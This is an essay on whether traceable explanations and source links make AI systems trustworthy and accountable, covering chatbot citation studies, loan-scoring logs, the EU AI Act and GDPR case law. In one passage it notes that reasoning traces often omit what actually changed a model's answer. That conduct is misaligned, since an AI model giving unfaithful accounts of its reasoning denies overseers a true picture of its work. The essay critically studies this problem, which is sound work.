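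In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people about a proposed system that would analyse patients' online reviews of doctors and hospitals. About 82 percent said explanations would increase their trust in it. In written comments, some wanted to trace a result back to the original review, and one disliked the idea of automation "without an option to see the original text". In *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Drzyzga (2026) asked 179 students what mattered to them in systems that make recommendations. The median rating for explanations of the criteria behind a result was 5 out of 5, though opinions about explanations in general varied widely.

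Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust their electrical stimulation in response. The clinicians' strongest concerns were whether the device was safe and whether it helped patients. Only three mentioned formal explanation methods, such as feature importance or counterfactuals, without prompting. Nine saw little value in knowing the model's technical details, and one wanted links to the publications that supported a finding.

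The way the researchers asked probably explains much of the difference. Few people would say in a survey that they trust recommendations nobody can verify, but verification may not be the first thing they think about at work.

Neither kind of answer shows what effect traceable explanations have. The 60 people in Alamoudi and Solaiman's survey were judging a system that did not yet exist, and fewer than half of the Romanian respondents were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices. Asking for explanations in a survey takes no effort, but opening a link at work takes time. The 87.8 percent were also asked when they would withhold trust. Someone who refuses to trust a system without links could trust it as soon as the links appear and never open one.

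### What a link lets its reader check

A good link from a claim to the analysis behind it can clear up ambiguity in the claim's wording. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. Suppose it reports that 31.3 percent of South African mobile users abandon their sessions between filling a cart and checking out. A manager may wonder whether that is a percentage of all these users or only of those who put something in a cart.

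The model in this chatbot does its calculations by calling fixed analysis tools, which store every step and result in a table. It links each figure in its answer to the table cells behind it. If the manager hovers over "31.3 percent", a panel shows that 67.3 percent of the visitors added an item to their cart and 36 percent reached the checkout. The manager can see, without reading any code, that the figure is the difference between the two and is therefore a share of all visitors.

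The bank's chatbot could make its answers about lending policy just as easy to check, because the policy document defines the policy. A risk estimate is harder to check. The officer can confirm the applicant's income, the debt and the 25 percent limit, and still not know whether 31 percent is a good estimate. No document contains the answer, which depends on how the applicant would have handled a loan the bank is not going to make.

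In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) examine why people who get AI advice with explanations rarely make better decisions than either the person or the AI would make alone. They argue that explanations disappoint mainly because they often don't let people verify that the AI's output is correct. They consider an explanation useful only to the extent that it allows this verification, and spelling out the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make that possible. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

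If they are right, trace links often can't support the trust argument. But many errors occur outside the prediction itself. The credit file may still list a repaid loan, someone may have mistyped the income, or the bank may have refused an applicant whose estimate was under the limit. A link to the right record exposes all of these errors.

A link can also expose a bad prediction if it leads to an input that makes no sense. One of the clinicians Schopp and colleagues interviewed had worked on a project in which an algorithm's predictions turned out to depend on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. The clinician had the medical knowledge to recognize the problem from seeing which input mattered, but most other people would have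 learned nothing from it.

### How often people open the links

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users in *When Should I Trust This?* and found that 947 said they verified some answers but not all, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

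Researchers find less checking when they record what people do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to put questions to nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, without giving them instructions about references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Most of the chatbots still received satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even though their task was to judge its accuracy.

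Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for other people. They also asked questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and nothing depended on the answers. A loan officer might be more careful. Still, interviews in the US and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people use news and AI chatbots, had similar results. Most interviewees treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few checked the sources every time.

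Links can increase trust even when nobody follows them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* tested this by adding zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers, some relevant and others random. Citations raised people's trust even when they were random and so gave no reason to believe the answer.

It isn't clear how large this effect is in general. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a picture of one chatbot answer with source icons under it, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, or neither. The icons led to slightly more trust than a confidence percentage did, but not to significantly more than having no indicator.

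A defender of traceability could reply that users only need to check when it matters, and this is partly right. In the survey, 38.9 percent said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check, and an officer could similarly open the credit file only for large loans. But users also have to pick the answers that are wrong, which is hard when the error looks plausible, such as a debt given as 24,000 dollars when the true figure is 18,000. When Warren and colleagues asked people whether they skipped fact-checking unless the information seemed obviously false, the average response was neutral, so presumably a fair number do.

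Users cannot simply rely on other people's checks, which so far have not made chatbots' citations reliable, as the tests by Onweller and colleagues showed. This is true even though thousands of people may read the same web page, one of them may report an error, and the publisher has a reason to get things right. Such checks work even less well for the bank's letters, because each letter goes to a single applicant. If neither the officer nor the applicant opens the link, nobody will, unless an auditor happens to choose that letter.

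### Whether checking catches errors

People who don't check answers are poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw answers as pictures, so they could not open any sources. Some answers contained serious mistakes, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, or a usual starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day, instead of 100, for the blood pressure drug labetalol. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63.

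Law and colleagues tested how people judge statements when they can see the evidence. Their experiment is close to what the bank would need because it used deliberately altered figures and compared groups with and without evidence. Each of 90 participants rated ten statements about the online shop, four of which were wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw program code with its output, and the third saw panels like the one that explained the 31.3 percent.

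| What participants saw | Correct statements | Incorrect statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panels with the analysis steps | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

When shown no evidence, people rated the wrong statements higher than the right ones. The panels seem to have solved this problem, but the system marked each wrong claim in red and highlighted the figure that contradicted it, so participants only had to believe the marking, which was always right. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if the system had missed an error or flagged a correct figure.

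The results for code better show what people can find for themselves, because nothing in the code was marked. More than half of the group that saw code were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The group was much less inclined to believe the wrong statements than people without evidence, but its average rating was almost exactly neutral, so the code left people doubtful without convincing them that the statements were wrong. One participant concluded that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". Neither group had to click on anything to see the evidence.

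The kind of evidence users see also affects whether their trust is well-founded. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true, using either passages from a search engine or an explanation from a language model that had assessed the claim. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong.

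An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose the model is right about 80 claims out of 100. Readers of its explanations judge 90 percent of those 80 correctly, but only 30 percent of the other 20:

0.9 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 72 + 6 = 78

Readers of the passages also score 78 percent overall, and their accuracy is the same whether or not the model would have been wrong. The two groups are equally accurate, but only the passages protect people from the model's mistakes, so accuracy and reliance need to be measured separately.

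Giving people both the explanation and the passages was no better than giving them the passages alone. A bank that wants its officers to catch mistakes therefore has a reason to show them the credit report entry before the chatbot's summary of it. Language models have become more accurate since 2023, but a reader who believes convincing explanations will still be misled whenever one is wrong.

The best evidence for the trust argument comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Participants answered questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely on the model more, including when it was wrong. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, as calibrated trust requires. According to Warren and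 colleagues, the sources still did not eliminate overreliance. The study's researchers add that broken links or junk sources would presumably not help, so this benefit cannot be assumed for a bank chatbot that cites the wrong paragraph.

### From a judgement to a decision

People trust a chatbot less when they find out that its answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues eventually told their participants whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Which indicator they had seen made no significant difference at that point.

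The drop in trust in the experiment by Law and colleagues looks like an improvement, although a large drop after a single mistake can be an overreaction. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants whose panels marked the errors rated the chatbot's overall reliability 0.77 on average, while those with code rated it 1.80. Four of the chatbot's ten statements were wrong, so the lower rating seems more accurate.

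Neither experiment required anyone to act on their judgement. Law and colleagues acknowledge that a person who recognises a wrong claim may not know how to correct it. Sometimes the person isn't allowed to correct it. In Tomsett and colleagues' lending scenario, an employee who only passes on results can check every figure but cannot change the decision. The bank could fix this by letting employees hold back a letter and ask for the case to be scored again, but not by improving the explanation.

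Users may also base their trust on something other than checking the explanation. The clinicians interviewed by Schopp and colleagues were more willing to trust recommendations that agreed with their own reasoning or "gut feeling". An experienced doctor's intuition has some value, but a doctor who relies on it alone will accept the system's errors when they match the doctor's own and reject its advice when it draws on something the doctor missed. A link helps here only if the doctor also opens it when the system agrees with them.

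### Displays that make checking easier

If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help by making verification possible, a display that makes verification easier should help more. People seem to respond to small differences in effort. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, and hovering shows a preview without opening another page. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that in a rush she would probably not check a source, because it meant extra work.

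The interviewees preferred an excerpt from the source that was linked to a particular claim and opened in place with a dropdown. For example, the loan officer could click on "24,000 dollars" to see the relevant lines of the credit report under the sentence. This saves most of the work of checking, but the officer sees only the text that the system selects. Suppose paragraph 4 of the lending policy sets the 25 percent limit and paragraph 5 makes an exception for existing customers. An excerpt from paragraph 4 would confirm the chatbot's answer but leave out the exception, so the officer still needs a way to open the whole page.

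Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer has a similar drawback. Warren and colleagues mention earlier research in which it made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

Reasoning traces are harder to present because they are long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averages more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question. The paper's system, also called ReTrace, shows an overview first. A second language model sorts the steps of a trace into phases, such as exploring a solution or verifying it, and summarises each phase in a sentence. Clicking on a phase opens its parts, and clicking again opens the original text. One version of the system arranges the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

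Eighteen people each examined three traces written by the model DeepSeek-R1, one in each format. The traces covered a word problem, a logic puzzle and a question about a history text.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy, from 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was verification, in percentage points (median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
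| Workload, from 0 to 100 (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Participants who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

All but one participant preferred the new displays to plain text. The displays made the traces easier to understand, although the second row's result is inflated because both versions show the share of verification on the screen. The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right, and they did not save a significant amount of time.

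The problems may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. In the word problem, someone sells 48 clips in one month and half as many in the next, and a reader can add up the total without looking at the trace. A harder task might show that the displays help people find mistakes.

Even then, readers would be finding mistakes in what the model wrote. Felder and colleagues don't claim that a trace accurately describes the processes inside the model, and in the hint experiments traces often left out what had changed the answer. ReTrace could present a misleading account very clearly to an officer. Most participants who commented on trust linked it to understanding the reasoning better. Similarly, some of the nursing staff in Meske and colleagues' study felt more confident after a short explanation that they hadn't fully understood. A display that makes a trace pleasant to read could increase trust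 in this way without improving anyone's judgement.

### When a check is worth the officer's time

A loan officer with forty applications a day cannot open everything. Checking a figure pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the officer's time costs the bank a dollar a minute, one debt figure in 50 is wrong, and catching a wrong one saves the bank an average of 300 dollars in complaints and lost business. A check that always finds the error is then worth 0.02 × 300, or 6 dollars.

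| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link opens the right entry in the credit report, which takes two minutes to check | 6 dollars | 2 dollars | Yes |
| The link opens the whole file, and the officer needs ten minutes | 6 dollars | 10 dollars | No |
| The link opens the right entry, but only one figure in 500 is wrong | 0.60 dollars | 2 dollars | No |

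The first two links lead to the same evidence, but the officer has good reason to use only the faster one. A bank that adds slow links to its letters may therefore get complete coverage but hardly any checks.

The benefit also varies between applicants. If the estimate is 26 percent, correcting a small error in the debt could bring it under the 25 percent limit and change the decision. At 60 percent, the same error would make the letter inaccurate, but correcting it would probably not change the decision. An officer with time for ten checks should spend most of them on cases close to the limit.

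Not checking can be sensible when errors are rare. Fok and Weld distinguish between outcome-graded and strategy-graded appropriate reliance. An officer who skips a check and passes on a wrong figure has relied on the system inappropriately by the outcome-graded standard, but may have done the right thing by the strategy-graded standard, given how unlikely an error was. The students who ignored references about autumn leaves may not have been careless by the strategy-graded standard either.

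But this defence works only if the officer knows roughly how often the system is wrong. Using the links to check two randomly chosen applications a day would take about four minutes and produce 500 checks in a 250-day working year. If one figure in 50 is wrong, the officer would expect to find about ten errors. The officer would then have grounds for trusting or distrusting the letters whose links nobody opened. The sample has to be random, because officers who open only suspicious files will overestimate the error rate. The checks also have to continue, because the rate may change when the bank retrains the forest or switches to another credit bureau.

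The result of the calculation depends heavily on whose losses it includes. A wrongful refusal that costs the bank 300 dollars might cost the applicant 3,000, for example if they have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. If we count only the applicant's loss, a check is worth 60 dollars, and even the ten-minute search through the whole file is worthwhile. An officer whose manager expects forty decisions a day has little reason to consider the applicant's loss unless somebody at the bank is held accountable for the mistake.

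## Does a traceable explanation make anyone accountable?

Defenders of traceability argue that trace links make somebody answer for a wrongful refusal. Their argument has four steps:

1. The trace shows what went wrong.
2. It shows whose act or omission that was.
3. That party must answer for it.
4. The applicant can get the mistake corrected.

Good records may be enough to establish what happened and who did it, but they can't make a bank reply to a complaint or reconsider a loan. That takes a law, a contract or a manager with authority, so accountability depends on institutions as well as on the explanation.

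### Three mistakes behind the same letter

If the credit file still lists the repaid loan, the applicant can find the entry and show a receipt that contradicts it. Either the lender failed to report the repayment or the bureau failed to record it, and their logs should show which. But if the forest still returns 27 percent after the bureau corrects the entry, the refusal stands, though the corrected file may help the applicant with the next lender.

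A badly trained model is much harder to trace. Kirat and colleagues list five choices that people make in training: the data, the type of model, whether to minimise the average error or that of the worst-off group, how to measure an error, and the benchmark for testing. They reproduce an experiment with invented data in which a model trained to minimise average error was right about 97 percent of a majority group and 58 percent of a minority. Training for the worst-off group instead gave 83 and 82 percent. If one applicant in ten belongs to the minority, the overall accuracy of the two models is:

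0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 58 = 93.1 percent

0.9 × 83 + 0.1 × 82 = 82.9 percent

A developer who looked only at average performance would choose the model that fails the minority. A refused applicant from that group could follow every link in the letter and find nothing wrong, because the figures are correct and debt did raise the estimate. The fault appears only when somebody compares the model's results across groups. Even then, the records may show that one team chose the data, another chose the type of model and a committee approved the tests. The remedy is to retrain the model, which a bank is unlikely to do for one applicant.

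In the last case, the system detects that the credit report disagrees with the applicant's bank statements and warns the officer, who closes the warning after two seconds and sends the letter. A log with a user name and a time immediately shows who failed to look into the warning. It probably won't show how many earlier warnings were false alarms, or how many decisions the officer's manager expected that day.

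### What the EU's AI Act requires

If the bank also lends in the European Union, the EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Under the Act, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, and a company that uses one is the deployer. The bank is both because it built the forest it uses. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the "high-risk" uses in the Act's Annex III.

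Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu specifies what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as the aai-institute guide notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Some companies may misread this. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance document, presents the biometric list as a minimum for every high-risk system.

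The bank could probably comply with a log that recorded each run and its score but not what raised the score. Parchmann and colleagues found that the rules for medical imaging are similarly flexible. They require traceability throughout a system's life but allow technical measures of varying effectiveness.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers enough information to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted in *How should an explanation be?*, a comparison of legal and technical requirements for explanations by Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025). The instructions must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and performance for particular groups. A bank that had bought its forest could use them to discover the poor results for a minority. But the applicant doesn't receive these instructions, and they describe the system rather than any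 one decision.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues paraphrase the article as also covering the related input data, but its text doesn't mention input data. The bank could therefore explain that the score decided the case and that debt counted most, without linking either statement to a record.

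A 2026 amendment postponed many of these duties. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 13. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

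Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. An older copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A court may have to decide whether an applicant can use the right before then.

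The Act might not apply to an older random forest at all. Under the amended Article 111, it covers operators of most high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear from the article whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

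AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) expects Article 86 to matter mainly where people make the final decision with the help of software, for example when officials investigate people an algorithm has flagged for possible fraud. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and an older law usually provides it for fully automated decisions about people.

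### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

That older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means for credit scores.

A mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, there were clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal indicated the opposite.

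The Austrian court's expert recommended that CK receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, so the forest's log of 4,000 test results would fail, even if it was complete. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A table of estimated risks at different levels of debt would show the effect of debt.

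The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the forest had relied on credit inquiries, the bank could not satisfy the Court with a readable letter about debt. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the profile behind the refusal. A separate part of the same right of access covers checking whether the personal data are correct.

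The company had objected that further details would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects on this ground, or because the information includes other people's data, must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests in each case. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Some trace links may therefore be visible to a judge but not to the applicant.

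| Rule | What a trace could satisfy | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Records of each run, its inputs and the model version | Monitoring, which requires somebody to act on the logs |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Evidence for the accuracy figures in the instructions | Instructions that staff can understand and use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Evidence of the score's role and the main factors | A clear explanation for the applicant |
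| GDPR, right of access | Which data the company used, and the procedure it really applied | Conciseness, and a ruling on trade secrets |
| GDPR, right to contest | Grounds for a challenge | A person who reviews the decision |

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how a system reached a decision, from justifications, which show that the decision was lawful and fair. A trace can show that the bank refused everyone above 25 percent, but not that the limit was lawful or that the bank was entitled to use the data. An auditor needs a standard to compare the record with before concluding that something went wrong.

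Their mapping has five technical requirements for explanations:

- Complexity: how easily can the reader understand it?
- Fidelity: how closely does it match the model?
- Accuracy: how well does it work on new cases?
- Robustness: do similar cases get similar explanations?
- Homogeneity: is it equally faithful for different groups?

There are also five legal requirements: normativity (fitting the explanation to the applicable laws), purposefulness (fitting it to its aim, such as letting an applicant contest a refusal), truthfulness, intelligibility and accessibility. Traceability is not on either list, although a trace would help to establish truthfulness.

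The bank would use the mapping in three layers. It would first work out which laws apply and what the explanation is for, since these determine the information it needs. It would then choose a method and test, for instance, whether letters to women are as faithful as letters to men. Finally, it would check the finished explanation against the legal requirements and start again if something was missing.

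The mapping is a useful reminder that lawyers and developers mean different things by a good explanation, but its measure of fidelity is too weak for the legal purpose. The measure is how often the explanation and the model predict the same output. An explanation could score very well and still give the wrong reason, as in Rudin's example of re-arrest predictions. The researchers call their technical overview incomplete and have not tried the mapping on a real system.

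In 2020, the Hague District Court found a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud unlawful. One factor against the state was that it had not provided enough information for people to understand its decisions or be convinced that they were lawful. A court can therefore hold an operator accountable for failing to provide a trace, as well as for what a trace reveals.

### Explanations in hazard logs

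Courts usually become involved after a decision has harmed someone. The British National Health Service's safety standards for health software require organisations to look for problems earlier. They must keep a hazard log, which lists possible dangers, the measures against them and the supporting evidence. They also need a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

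The standards don't specify how to record evidence about an AI model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanation outputs to these existing documents at five points: when identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks and monitoring the model in use.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP values combined over many cases showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and blood lactate, so the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team would record this in the hazard log, add data and retrain the model. The team would then add new SHAP and LIME results to the safety case and watch for later changes in how the model used its inputs.

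Gigiu treats such evidence as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be weighed alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. This is sensible because SHAP and LIME often disagree. A plausible LIME explanation after retraining would not prove that the model now catches the unusual cases. The hospital needs to test the model on such patients to establish that.

The framework's main attraction for accountability is that it links an explanation to a recorded hazard and a measure to address it, so a clinical safety officer can check whether anyone carried out the measure. If a hospital had logged a hazard in May and done nothing about it by September, it could hardly claim in an inquiry that nobody knew. But the framework is a proposal by one independent researcher, and no one has tested it in a working hospital.

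### Who controls the records

The bank writes its own logs, so it can leave out an event, alter an entry or delete the file. It can also choose a flattering explanation. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues cite research on "fair-washing", in which simple rules fitted to a model make it look fairer than it is. CK apparently received wrong information, which shows why an explanation from the company under investigation isn't enough.

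Tamper-evident logs solve part of this problem. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Gigiu recommends linking explanation records to hashes of the model or data, so that an auditor can tell which version they describe. A bank could also chain its log entries together by including the previous hash, h, in each new calculation:

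h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If the bank changes entry 1 in June, every later hash changes too. The bank could hide this by recalculating the whole chain, unless it had sent the latest hash to a regulator each evening. In that case, the regulator's hashes from March would no longer match the bank's.

The chain proves that nobody has altered an entry since the bank sent the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the bank recorded every event. Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the log, such as the credit bureau's record of what it sent or the results of test applications they submit.

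They also need the power to gain access to companies and their records. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, enter premises, copy records, question staff and order companies to preserve data. It can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. These powers cover only the systems the AI Office supervises, so national authorities would normally oversee a bank's own credit model. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, can obtain documentation through those authorities.

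### Blaming the nearest person

The officer who closed the warning is the easiest person to blame, because the log records the officer's name and the time. Suppose ten of the officer's forty daily applications produce warnings, nine of them false alarms, and each warning takes six minutes to investigate. Investigating them all would take an hour a day and uncover one real problem. If the manager allows no time for this, the officer will start closing warnings unread. A trace that ends at the officer's click leaves out the manager and the developer who designed the warnings.

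Investigators can correct for this by comparing officers. If one closes 95 percent of warnings unread and the others close 20 percent, investigators have reason to question that officer. If they all close 95 percent, the problem is more likely to be the workload or the warnings. The bank should also log who set the daily target, who approved the warning system and what false-alarm rate they accepted. The AI Act's biometric rule requires logs to identify only the people who verify a result, which would not protect them from unfair blame.

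When many people contributed to a mistake, the trace may lead to all of them without showing that any one was at fault. The law can deal with this by deciding in advance who must answer. The Court of Justice did this for credit scores in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. According to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore owed CK an explanation, even though the phone operator had refused her. Article 86 similarly places the duty on the deployer.

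This changes the order of the original argument, because the bank can be required to answer to the applicant before anyone knows who made the mistake. The bank can then use the trace to pursue the lender or the bureau. The applicant doesn't have to find out which company in the chain was at fault. But someone still has to correct the original record, or the next lender will receive the same wrong figure.

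### What logs reveal about other people

A complete log of loan decisions contains thousands of people's incomes and debts, along with a minute-by-minute record of each officer's work. The year of scores that the expert proposed to give CK would also have contained other people's data. Access controls and pseudonyms reduce the risk, and a court can examine sensitive records without passing them on.

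Deleting logs early protects privacy but destroys evidence. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's document. If an applicant discovers the repaid loan in the eighth month, the bank might no longer have a record of the forest's input data.

The bank could solve this by sending each applicant a copy of the record with the letter, then deleting its own copy on schedule and keeping only the hash. If an applicant later complains, the hash will confirm that their copy is genuine. The bank would need to include a random code in the record, or somebody could guess its contents from the hash by trying likely incomes and debts.

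A traceable explanation works for a single complaint but not for a badly trained model, which auditors can detect only by comparing its results for many people. They may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check whether the model fails a minority. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide notes that the 2026 amendment broadened the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias.

### A trace without the power to contest

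Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. An explanation does not guarantee either, as CK's dispute over a contract worth 10 euros a month shows. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her adequate information, and the ruling became final. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing further. The Court of Justice did not give its judgment until February 2025, more than five years after the ruling and longer than most people would persist over such a small contract. The case then had to return to Vienna.

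In many cases where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation exists mainly to help people use these rights effectively. These rights will help only if the person who reviews the case can change the outcome.

The bank could put that reviewer's contact details in the letter, next to the link to the credit file, and promise a new decision within a fixed time after any correction. The reviewer would also need authority to make exceptions to the 25 percent limit, since this applicant's corrected estimate is still 27 percent.
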